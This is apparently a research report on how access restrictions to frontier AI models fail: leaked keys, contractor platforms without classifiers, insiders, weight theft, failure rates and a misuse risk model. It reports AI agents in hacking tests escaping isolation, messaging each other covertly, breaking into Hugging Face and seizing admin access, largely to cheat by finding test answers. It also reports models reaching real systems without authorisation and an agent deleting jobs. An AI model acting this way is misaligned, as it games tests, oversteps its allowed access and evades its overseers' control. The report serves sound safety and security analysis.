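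An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data. The separation that had protected METR in March failed here because someone had put sensitive data in the wrong place. METR has since moved its public services away from its internal systems, hired a head of security, made its credentials expire sooner and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

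An evaluator can also expose outside systems to an unguarded model without anyone stealing a key. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were intentionally run without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

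Here the model got out, rather than an intruder getting in, but Anthropic had again relied on another organisation to keep an unguarded model isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that it had mostly depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had done a great deal of security work that spring, but wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

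Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules. It asked evaluators to:

- keep the test environment off the internet by default, apart from a connection to the model;
- store API keys outside that environment;
- verify the configuration before every evaluation;
- monitor the model as it works, and stop the test if it goes beyond the agreed limits.

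These rules are mainly meant to contain models, but keeping keys outside the environment also protects against theft. The key that METR lost in March was on the same server as its agents. In August, Anthropic was still writing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The British think tank RUSI has made the most systematic attempt to map the risks of giving evaluators access. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on discussions with individual experts. The 39 participants included AI developers, evaluators, red teamers and security specialists. Google supported the project.

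The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much eight kinds of access contribute to eight kinds of risk. The rating is high if the access is a main way of making an attack possible, medium if it helps significantly, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows five of the eight risks. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

| What the evaluator can do or see | Model theft | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that lasts too long |
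|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| See the configuration, such as standing instructions | – | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| See training data | – | Low | High | Medium | – |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
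| Use the tools and connections around the model | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Reach the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. They consider access that allows changes to a model's internals the most dangerous, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results carry the least risk overall. Stolen credentials and access that people forget to revoke make the other risks worse, so they recommend strong controls against both for every kind of evaluation.

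The matrix is a useful checklist, but it can't supply numbers for a safety case. Its ratings are expert judgements of how much each kind of access would help an attack, not how often attacks happen, and its creators call them indicative. Many of the supporting examples also come from settings other than evaluation, because companies have disclosed few incidents that involve evaluators.

At least one gap in the matrix looks like an oversight. The matrix gives no rating for stolen credentials where an evaluator can use the tools and connections around a model, even though Hurel and colleagues elsewhere list API keys as part of this kind of access and stolen credentials as one of its risks. METR lost its key from this kind of setup.

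The matrix has no separate row for a model without its classifiers, which is a bigger limitation for arguments about misuse. An evaluator who queries the public version of Claude Fable 5.1 is in the same row as one who queries an unguarded model, although a thief would gain far more from the unguarded model. METR's own classification handles this better because it counts any key to a model without its normal safeguards as sensitive, however little the user can see of the model's internals.

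### Better tests and greater exposure

An evaluator who can only ask a model questions can try only some of the possible inputs, and may misunderstand why the model gave a particular answer. One who can train the model further or inspect its internals has a better chance of finding abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. But the same access would also help a thief or a dishonest employee, and if the weights leak, the developer can't recall the copies the way it can cancel a stolen access key. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

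Developers have often responded by giving evaluators less access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to provide "sufficient access", including to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues note that there is no agreement on what is sufficient. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

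That recommendation is sound, because restricting evaluators is also risky. If a tester can't examine the model closely enough to find a dangerous ability, the developer may release it to millions of people believing it is harmless. This failure is harder to recognise than a discovered leak from an evaluator, because a weak test that misses something looks like a success.

The number of people with access matters, as well as how deep their access goes. The feedback workers could only talk to the models, which is one of the less risky kinds of access in the matrix, but there were about 50,000 of them and the classifiers were off. A dozen researchers who can inspect a model's internals for a month, on machines the developer controls, may well add less risk of misuse than those workers did.

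Hurel and colleagues suggest ways to provide deep access more safely. The developer can keep the weights in a secure environment that prevents copying, limit each evaluator to the access a particular test needs, and make credentials expire automatically. It can also assess an evaluator's security before granting access and require prompt notice of any breach. The evaluator shares much of this responsibility, since it decides where its staff keep their credentials.

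These controls have drawbacks. METR needed a head of security and outside consultants, which a small university group might not be able to afford. If testers work only on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to watch what they try and prepare for it, which makes the evaluation less independent.

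## Employees, internal systems and stolen weights

Developers often give their own staff the least restricted versions of a model, assuming that only trusted people can reach it inside the company. For this to be true, the staff must be honest and in control of their own accounts. The company's systems must also keep outsiders away from the model and prevent the model itself from leaving the company.

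### Why internal versions have fewer safeguards

Like outside evaluators, a developer's own testers need versions of a model without safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy required evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test models without harmlessness training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic's biology red teams used an earlier "helpful-only" version without this training.

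Other internal versions are unfinished, or are research models that no customer will use, so the developer has less reason to add the safeguards it builds for products. Staff also do legitimate work that classifiers would block, such as studying how a model responds to dangerous requests.

Anthropic has applied a separate standard to internal use since October 2024, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Systems open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming, while internal use, safety testing and use by trusted users required access controls and monitoring instead. A thief who takes over an employee's account may therefore get a less guarded model than one who takes over a customer's.

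### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed employees among the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covered, but a footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

Anthropic justified the wider exclusion by saying that its main concern about weapons at this level was that many people might get an unguarded model. It thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for a thief who keeps the copy, but an employee who published the weights would give many people an unguarded model at once.

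The footnote also left it unclear whether people outside Anthropic could be insiders. In November 2025, a critic argued online that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic serves Claude from many Amazon and Google data centres, and it had just agreed to add Microsoft's. All three companies also develop AI. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines that hold them. The critic believed that a competent team could then extract the weights, and noted that Anthropic's own paper on secure hardware called for protections that most data centres lacked.

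The critic thought such a theft unlikely and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. But Anthropic had promised protection against this class of attacker, including those without a strong motive.

An Anthropic security executive replied in the comments that the ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Another employee argued that the scenario was out of scope, because people with authorised access at a partner company are insiders too. This employee was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and did not think a plot inside a cloud company added much to that risk.

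The employee later explained that they had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights. The policy's wording is broader, and the employee did not know why. The narrower reading helps the critic, because a data-centre manager without that access would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would cover a theft by that manager. The employee guessed that such a manager would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but was not confident.

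Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections.

The exchange did not settle whether Anthropic was breaking its policy, because nobody showed whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights. But the critic was right that the policy was unclear. The critic estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100.

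Another comment raised a problem with excluding any insiders. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Even if the standard excludes a large share of the engineers, Anthropic still has to stop criminals who use those engineers' accounts, which may take much the same controls as stopping the engineers themselves.

### Insiders in the 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer divides insiders into basic and sophisticated. Its strictest recommendation on insiders applies once AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 could not do either. Once AI can, Anthropic recommends that a developer have a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to cover everyone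 up to the chief executive, and it has to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than products and for staff who modify a model without permission.

Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and does not commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the attention to insiders but objected that Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether its argument was strong. Searching logs also works better against slow sabotage than against theft, because the company can't undo a theft it discovers a week later.

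The new policy does not settle whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. Anthropic suggests that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, but it is still calling for such a regime.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Someone who copies the weights and runs them on other machines avoids every identity check, login, classifier and ban, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that, for this reason, its red-teaming standard might be impossible to meet for a model with public weights.

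The developer can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, so the time needed to stop the misuse (*r* in the condition *d* + *r* < *h*) is effectively infinite. Noticing the theft immediately therefore helps only if the developer can interrupt the copying. The thief still needs expensive hardware to run a large model, which would hinder most individuals but not a state.

In June, Anthropic accepted that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, but it rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low. Both judgements can be right only if states are unlikely to try, as Anthropic believed, or if the model adds little to what they could already do.

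The evidence on how much the model would help is mixed. In one exercise, teams that paired biologists with AI specialists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But in a separate trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

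Anthropic also found that the model was more useful to people with more expertise. That makes theft by a state more worrying than theft by a novice, since a state can assign its own scientists to the work. The low rating relies heavily on states' priorities, which could change without Anthropic finding out.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what stopping a leading state might take. They plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft calls for:

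- a network with no connection to the outside world;
- separate enclaves for the weights, where only approved code can run;
- two people to authorise critical operations;
- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave.

The last of these could work even if an attacker got past the others. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, copying them out at one megabit per second would take about six months.

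The group wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It proposes five levels of staff vetting, the top two of which include interviews with employees and their referees. It leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, as a distinct form of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specifically for such models, although many of the defences against states would also help contain them.

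### OpenAI's July 2026 test

OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 show how this kind of insider threat can arise. The company had turned off the classifiers that guard its products to measure the most its models could do. It relied instead on a "highly isolated environment" (OpenAI, 2026). It assumed that the AI agents could not reach the open internet and that agents on separate tasks could not communicate.

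Both assumptions were wrong. The agents exchanged messages through shared software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. They were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

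OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed. In late May, one company team saw an agent using the message system and some forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders of that response didn't know agents had been communicating. The tests resumed, and the agents soon got out again.

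OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered all this on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first unintended internet access and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI did not realise its own test was responsible until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

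In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Sanjay Beri, who runs the security company Netskope, asked why OpenAI had not used a proper sandbox (an isolated environment for running risky software). OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Isolation is especially hard to guarantee when the model inside is good at finding such flaws, which is the ability OpenAI was testing.

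Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Because they studied the models' behavior, the public account of the security failures comes mostly from OpenAI, which had outside advisers check its understanding.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, paused some frontier training for two weeks, and began moving risky work into more isolated environments. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

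OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, and it may do worse on behaviour it hasn't seen before. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the missing safeguards had apparently been restraining the models as well as their users.

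### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were using an unreleased model, Model 2, which it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. thezvi suggested that Anthropic might also be holding Model 2 back because it is specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

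Keeping a model internal removes some risks. Nobody can reach it through a fake customer account, a reseller or an operator's product, and rivals can't train models on answers they buy. The developer also has far fewer users to watch, and knows who they are. If the main danger is that large numbers of novices will seek help with weapons, as Anthropic assumed in 2025, this is a strong argument that internal use is safer than release.

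It is a weaker argument against theft. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated research inside the company, which would give states a reason to steal models that no customer has used.

Keeping a model internal may increase the risk from its own behaviour. A model that works inside an AI company may be able to influence how the company trains its successors, and to alter the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic therefore expects the near-term risk of serious sabotage by AI to be greatest inside major AI companies. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Before it released Astra, OpenAI also warned that a model might take harmful actions without permission during internal development as well as after release.

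Outsiders also learn less about internal models. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days if the company itself determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The rule doesn't apply to a model whose only new danger is that it could help someone make a weapon. For that danger, Anthropic apparently relies on its staff being trustworthy and on nobody stealing the weights.

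## How often access assumptions fail

No developer appears to have published a failure rate for its access checks. The public record consists of incidents that someone noticed and chose to disclose, most of them at Anthropic. The table lists the main cases since 2025 in which people had access they should not have had, people had access without the intended safeguards, or an identity check went wrong.

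| Failure | People or accounts exposed | Time until discovery | Who found it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors: Anthropic's feedback platforms ran without biology classifiers | About 50,000 people | 11 months | Not published | No clear misuse found |
| Contractors: a key opened Claude Mythos Preview and other models | A few contractors, perhaps also a small online group | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview | Outside tip | None known |
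| Evaluator: a thief took METR's key to public models | One key | About three weeks | METR | About $600,000 of credits |
| Trusted access: a fault in OpenAI's identity checks | Not published | Not published | OpenAI | Some users lost approval; wrongful approvals unknown |
| Customers: hackers used stolen Claude keys | Not published | Not published; two campaigns lasted three weeks and a month | Anthropic | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations |
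| Customers: Chinese developers used fake accounts to copy Claude | About 24,000 accounts in the first case disclosed | Not published | Anthropic | More than 16 million exchanges collected |

Among other developers, xAI appears in the record only through the key that a US government employee leaked in July 2025.

The table leaves out incidents in which a model escaped from a test, and thefts and leaks of information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, lists several such thefts and leaks, including a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system and two accidental leaks at Anthropic in March 2026. They are evidence of weak security in general, but none of them let anyone use a restricted model.

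The number of failures depends heavily on what counts as one. Counting each account as a failure gives 24,000 from the fake customers alone. If a failure means that people outside the intended group had an unguarded configuration, the table contains two, both on Anthropic's contractor routes. It is also easy to count one event twice, for example by treating the Discord group and the contractors' key as separate failures. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links testing incidents at three developers to one outside company, so the incidents may have had a common cause.

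### Why the count is not a rate

Calculating how often access assumptions fail requires a denominator, such as the total time organisations have had access, which developers rarely publish. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Without the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many offenders Anthropic missed, readers can't tell whether the number of bans reflects common abuse or thorough enforcement.

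Sometimes the share of customers affected by a breach can't be calculated because the company doesn't disclose how many were affected. The AI hosting company Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. After two breaches in October 2026, it said only that the first had affected a "limited number of customer accounts", according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

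Even a complete rate may not apply elsewhere. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one in 47,000. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, says that when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access for a different hacking challenge, they acted against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, so a change of task and model can evidently matter far more than the statistical uncertainty in either figure. Both rates describe what models did, not how often people gained access.

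The count also omits undetected failures. The discovery times given in the table are all about two weeks or longer. According to Fortune (2026), the group using Mythos Preview still had access when Bloomberg reported on it. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that outside researchers discovered thieves had been taking customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms for months. That was data theft, but it, too, lasted because the service kept working and customers had nothing to notice.

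Failures are easier to find when they cause damage. At Anthropic, an employee's AI agents ran without monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, according to the blogger's commentary. If the agent had copied something instead, the company might still not know. Because failures that cause obvious damage are more likely to be found, known cases probably underrepresent the kind a careful spy would cause.

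The number of known incidents also rises when a company searches more thoroughly. According to Rep. Casar's office, nothing in Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins during tests suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found, in August, an incident from January. Few other developers could afford such a search.

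If only one failure in five ever becomes known, two known failures would suggest about ten in total. Nobody knows the real share, and it is probably lower for a stolen login than for a public website that suddenly stops working.

Finally, developers choose what to disclose. Anthropic appears most often in the table partly because it publishes long risk reports that include its own mistakes. Ranking developers by disclosed failures would penalise Anthropic for its openness and reward companies that investigated or disclosed less. The absence of Google and Meta from the table is therefore very weak evidence that their access checks work better.

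Even Anthropic's record is incomplete. The Next Web reports that the company removed one incident entirely from the public version of its August report, although Claude, which reviewed the draft at Anthropic's request, judged that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment. thezvi found the report mildly reassuring, but only assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst incidents.

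Laws that require companies to report incidents only partly solve this, because the duty starts only when a company learns of an incident. Lawsuits may reveal more. California alleges in its case against OpenAI that the company's agents escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The count above excludes this allegation because it concerns agents, not people gaining access. But if the figure is even roughly right, the incidents that make the news are a small part of the total.

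### What small numbers can still show

A period without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures happen independently at a steady rate of *λ* per organisation per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* organisation-years is *e*^(−*λn*). This chance falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3, so a period without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

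If 200 organisations are watched for half a year (100 organisation-years) and none has a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3% per organisation per year. Project Glasswing had accumulated a little over 100 organisation-years by early December, if all its partners joined promptly and stayed.

Across 200 organisations, a limit of 3% allows six failures a year. For a programme of that size to have a 90% chance of a year without a failure, the annual failure rate per organisation would have to be about 0.05%. To show this from experience alone, a developer would need about 5,700 organisation-years without a failure. That would take the whole programme 28 years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

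The limit also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If people notice only a share *p* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*pn*). For 100 organisation-years, that is 6% if they notice half of all failures and 15% if they notice one in five.

It isn't certain that Glasswing has a clean record. None of the hacking operations that Anthropic described in September used a restricted model. This could be because the restrictions were working, because thieves mostly wanted cheap access and had not tried very hard to get Mythos, or because the most skilled thieves had avoided detection.

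The independence assumption can fail badly when many people depend on one setting. Anthropic's 50,000 feedback workers looked like a large sample, but a single software flag controlled the classifiers for all of them. Until someone found the error, adding another 10,000 workers would have provided no more evidence that the flag was set correctly. An analyst should count the things that can fail independently, such as vendors, login systems and settings, and not just the people who rely on them.

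Those workers do provide some evidence about how often people misuse an unguarded model once they have it. If none of the 50,000 misused it, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the misuse rate of about one in 17,000. This holds only if Anthropic's review would have caught any misuse, including misuse by someone who took a red-teaming job as cover.

A similar calculation gives a range when failures have happened. Two observed failures are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. If the expected number were 0.24, there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or more failures, and if it were 7.2, only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer.

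Anthropic disclosed two failures on its contractor routes in the 14 months from May 2025, when it introduced the biology classifiers, to mid-July 2026, when the period covered by its August report ended. The underlying rate could therefore be anywhere from one every five years to six a year. Even the lowest rate in that range is too high for such failures to be once-in-a-generation accidents, unless the two had a common cause. That is possible, because they involved the same platforms.

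A count of events also leaves out how long each one lasts. The biology classifiers were off on the feedback platforms for 11 of those 14 months, so the assumption that they were on was false nearly 80% of the time. That percentage is probably more useful in a safety case than a count of one failure, since a reviewer wants to know whether the assumption is true today.

### Reference rates from general security

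Studies of ordinary data breaches are much larger. The latest annual study by Verizon (2026), the US telecoms company, covers more than 31,000 security incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the most capable hacking models.

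Verizon's percentages are the shares of breaches in which attackers got in by each method, so they don't measure how likely a company is to have a breach. A developer that had separately estimated its total breach rate could use them to divide that rate between causes.

eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13% of breaches began with stolen credentials and 31% with an exploited software flaw. These figures count only the first step of each breach. ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reports that nearly 38% of breaches in the 2024 edition involved compromised credentials.

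Most of the apparent fall may reflect a change in method. Descope (2026), which sells login software, argues this and says that credential abuse still appears at some stage in 39% of breaches. But SpyCloud (2026), another security company, gives the same 39% for only one category of breach, system intrusion, so Descope may have applied the figure too widely. The 13% figure is therefore safer to quote, as long as readers don't take it as the share of all breaches that involved stolen credentials.

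Either figure could understate the problem for AI models. Verizon's 2024 edition defined a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Somebody who steals an API key and only asks a model questions may see none of the victim's data, so the theft might not count. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been collecting AI keys. The figures could also overstate the problem, because they include many companies with worse security than a trusted access programme requires. A stolen password, for example, is of little use against a login that needs a physical key.

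Outside suppliers played a part in 48% of breaches in the 2026 DBIR. The share had already doubled from 15% to 30% the year before, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Three of the six AI failures in the table involve an outside organisation, although six cases are far too few to confirm the 48% figure. AI developers rely on suppliers for feedback, testing and computing, so the share of their breaches that involve suppliers could well be higher than average.

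One supplier can also cause several breaches at once. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion each traced an incident to the supplier Fireworks. The attacker in Uber's case used Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never went off.

Verizon's data are least helpful on insiders. People contributed to 62% of breaches, but this "human element" includes honest mistakes and employees tricked by attackers, so the figure doesn't measure how often staff deliberately abuse their access. Such abuse may also be under-reported, because employees with legitimate access leave fewer signs and companies can handle cases privately.

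### A range for each kind of access

The ranges below combine these calculations with judgement, and they depend on assumptions that are not well established. The range for evaluators depends on about fifteen organisations having had sensitive access for a year and on METR's stolen key being the only theft. For staff and weights, the range depends on five large developers each having gone two years without a failure.

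| Kind of access | Rough range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts and keys | Some in the wrong hands at any time, at every large developer | High |
| Vetted organisations | 0.1% to 15% per organisation per year | Low; the lower end is a guess |
| Vetted individuals | No defensible figure | None |
| Contractors and data vendors | One failure every five years to six a year, per developer | Moderate that failures are not rare; low for the numbers |
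| Outside evaluators | 0.2% to 40% per evaluator per year | Low |
| Staff accounts and weights | Anything up to 30% per developer per year | Very low |

The range for vetted organisations matters most to the new trusted access programmes. A programme with 200 partners would have one failure every five years at the lower end of the range and thirty a year at the upper end. A developer could defend the lower rate in a safety case for many models, but it would have to design the programme quite differently if it believed the higher one.

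## How a failure of access changes the estimated risk

For a safety case, a developer has to estimate how often access restrictions fail, and also how much harm people would do with the guarded model and with the unguarded one. Thirty failures a year might add almost nothing to the risk if only curious hobbyists got in, but a single failure could add a lot if it gave a weapons team a model without safeguards.

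The "uplift model" in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case for misuse safeguards is the fullest published method for working out how a failure of access changes the estimated risk. It estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds through one route, such as helping novices make a particular weapon.

### From time spent to expected harm

The method treats time as a novice's main obstacle. The longer novices work on a weapon, the better their chance of success, but most eventually give up. An AI assistant adds risk by letting them get further before they give up, and safeguards reduce that added risk by wasting their time.

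| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| *D* | Average damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| *f*(*t*) | How the time novices invest, *t*, varies between them | Threat experts |
| *pn*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI model | Threat experts |
| *pu*(*t*) | The same chance with an unguarded model | Threat experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
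| *Q* | Dangerous requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded model | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| *E*(*k*) | Extra time needed to get *k* requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The developer works out the success curve for the guarded model, *pg*(*t*), from the last three rows. With an unguarded model, *k* requests take *k*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes *E*(*k*) days longer:

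*pg*(*k*/*Q* + *E*(*k*)) = *pu*(*k*/*Q*)

The risk that the guarded model adds, *Rg*, is then the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average increase in the chance of success:

*Rg* = *aD* ∫ [*pg*(*t*) − *pn*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

Putting *pu* in place of *pg* gives *Ru*, the risk that the model would add without safeguards.

The published equation for the risk without a model contains *pu* where *pn* belongs. This is presumably a misprint, since the equations would otherwise never use *pn*. Taken literally, the equations would compare the guarded model with the unguarded one, so no guarded model could appear to add risk.

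Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 10 attempts a year and each successful attempt kills 1,000 people. Half of the novices give up after 60 days and the rest after 120. Evading the safeguards doubles the time every step takes, so a novice achieves as much in 120 days with the guarded model as in 60 days with the unguarded one.

| | Success after 60 days | Success after 120 days | Expected deaths per year | Deaths the model adds |
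|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5% | 1.5% | 100 | – |
| Unguarded model | 4% | 10% | 700 | 600 |
| Guarded model | 1% | 4% | 250 | 150 |

The safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk that the model adds.

The method gives odd results when safeguards are very good. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests however long it takes. If evading the safeguards takes long enough, *pg* falls below *pn*, and releasing the guarded model seems to make the world safer than having no model. Real novices would presumably give up on the model and go back to textbooks. A cautious developer would use the higher of the two curves.

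### What a ban costs

Access affects this calculation through *E*(*k*). The developer in the example bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and after each ban a novice has to spend time getting a new account. A know-your-customer check is meant to slow this down, and the developer separately tests how long it takes to get a new account.

Suppose that all the extra time in the example above comes from bans. Novices lose their account after every ten days of work and need ten days to get another under a false identity. Then a reseller starts selling verified accounts that are usable within an hour. The delay almost disappears, and the model adds nearly 600 deaths a year instead of 150, even though the model and its classifiers haven't changed. Since resellers already run thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts, a developer should probably base this estimate on the black-market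 price and delivery time of an account, not on how hard it is to sign up officially.

The equations have no term for a novice who gets an account on which the safeguards are off. In an appendix, Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer might give approved virologists access that other people don't have, but they don't model a leak of that access. Their safety case includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, based on the developer's own policies and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That judgement could have been correct for Anthropic's feedback platforms, and the classifiers would still have been off, because the company's own software flag turned them off.

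### How far to trust the numbers

Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but say that an uncertain model is generally better than none. The UK's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the method, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that it is not the only way to connect safeguard tests to decisions.

Some of its limits matter particularly for access. It covers only novices, so it can't estimate what a state or a skilled criminal group would do. It is hard to apply to harms that need few requests or happen quickly, including much hacking. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts and that AI affects the risk only by saving time. The nine cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) are less restrictive, because they let AI change the number of attackers, how often they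 attack and how much damage they do, as well as their chance of success.

The uncertainty of the inputs is a bigger problem. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It was 0.15% a year without advanced AI help, and 1.05% if AI could coach science graduates through the laboratory work and planning with no safeguards in place. The 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 12.75%, an 85-fold spread. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar, slightly lower medians, but they had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's.

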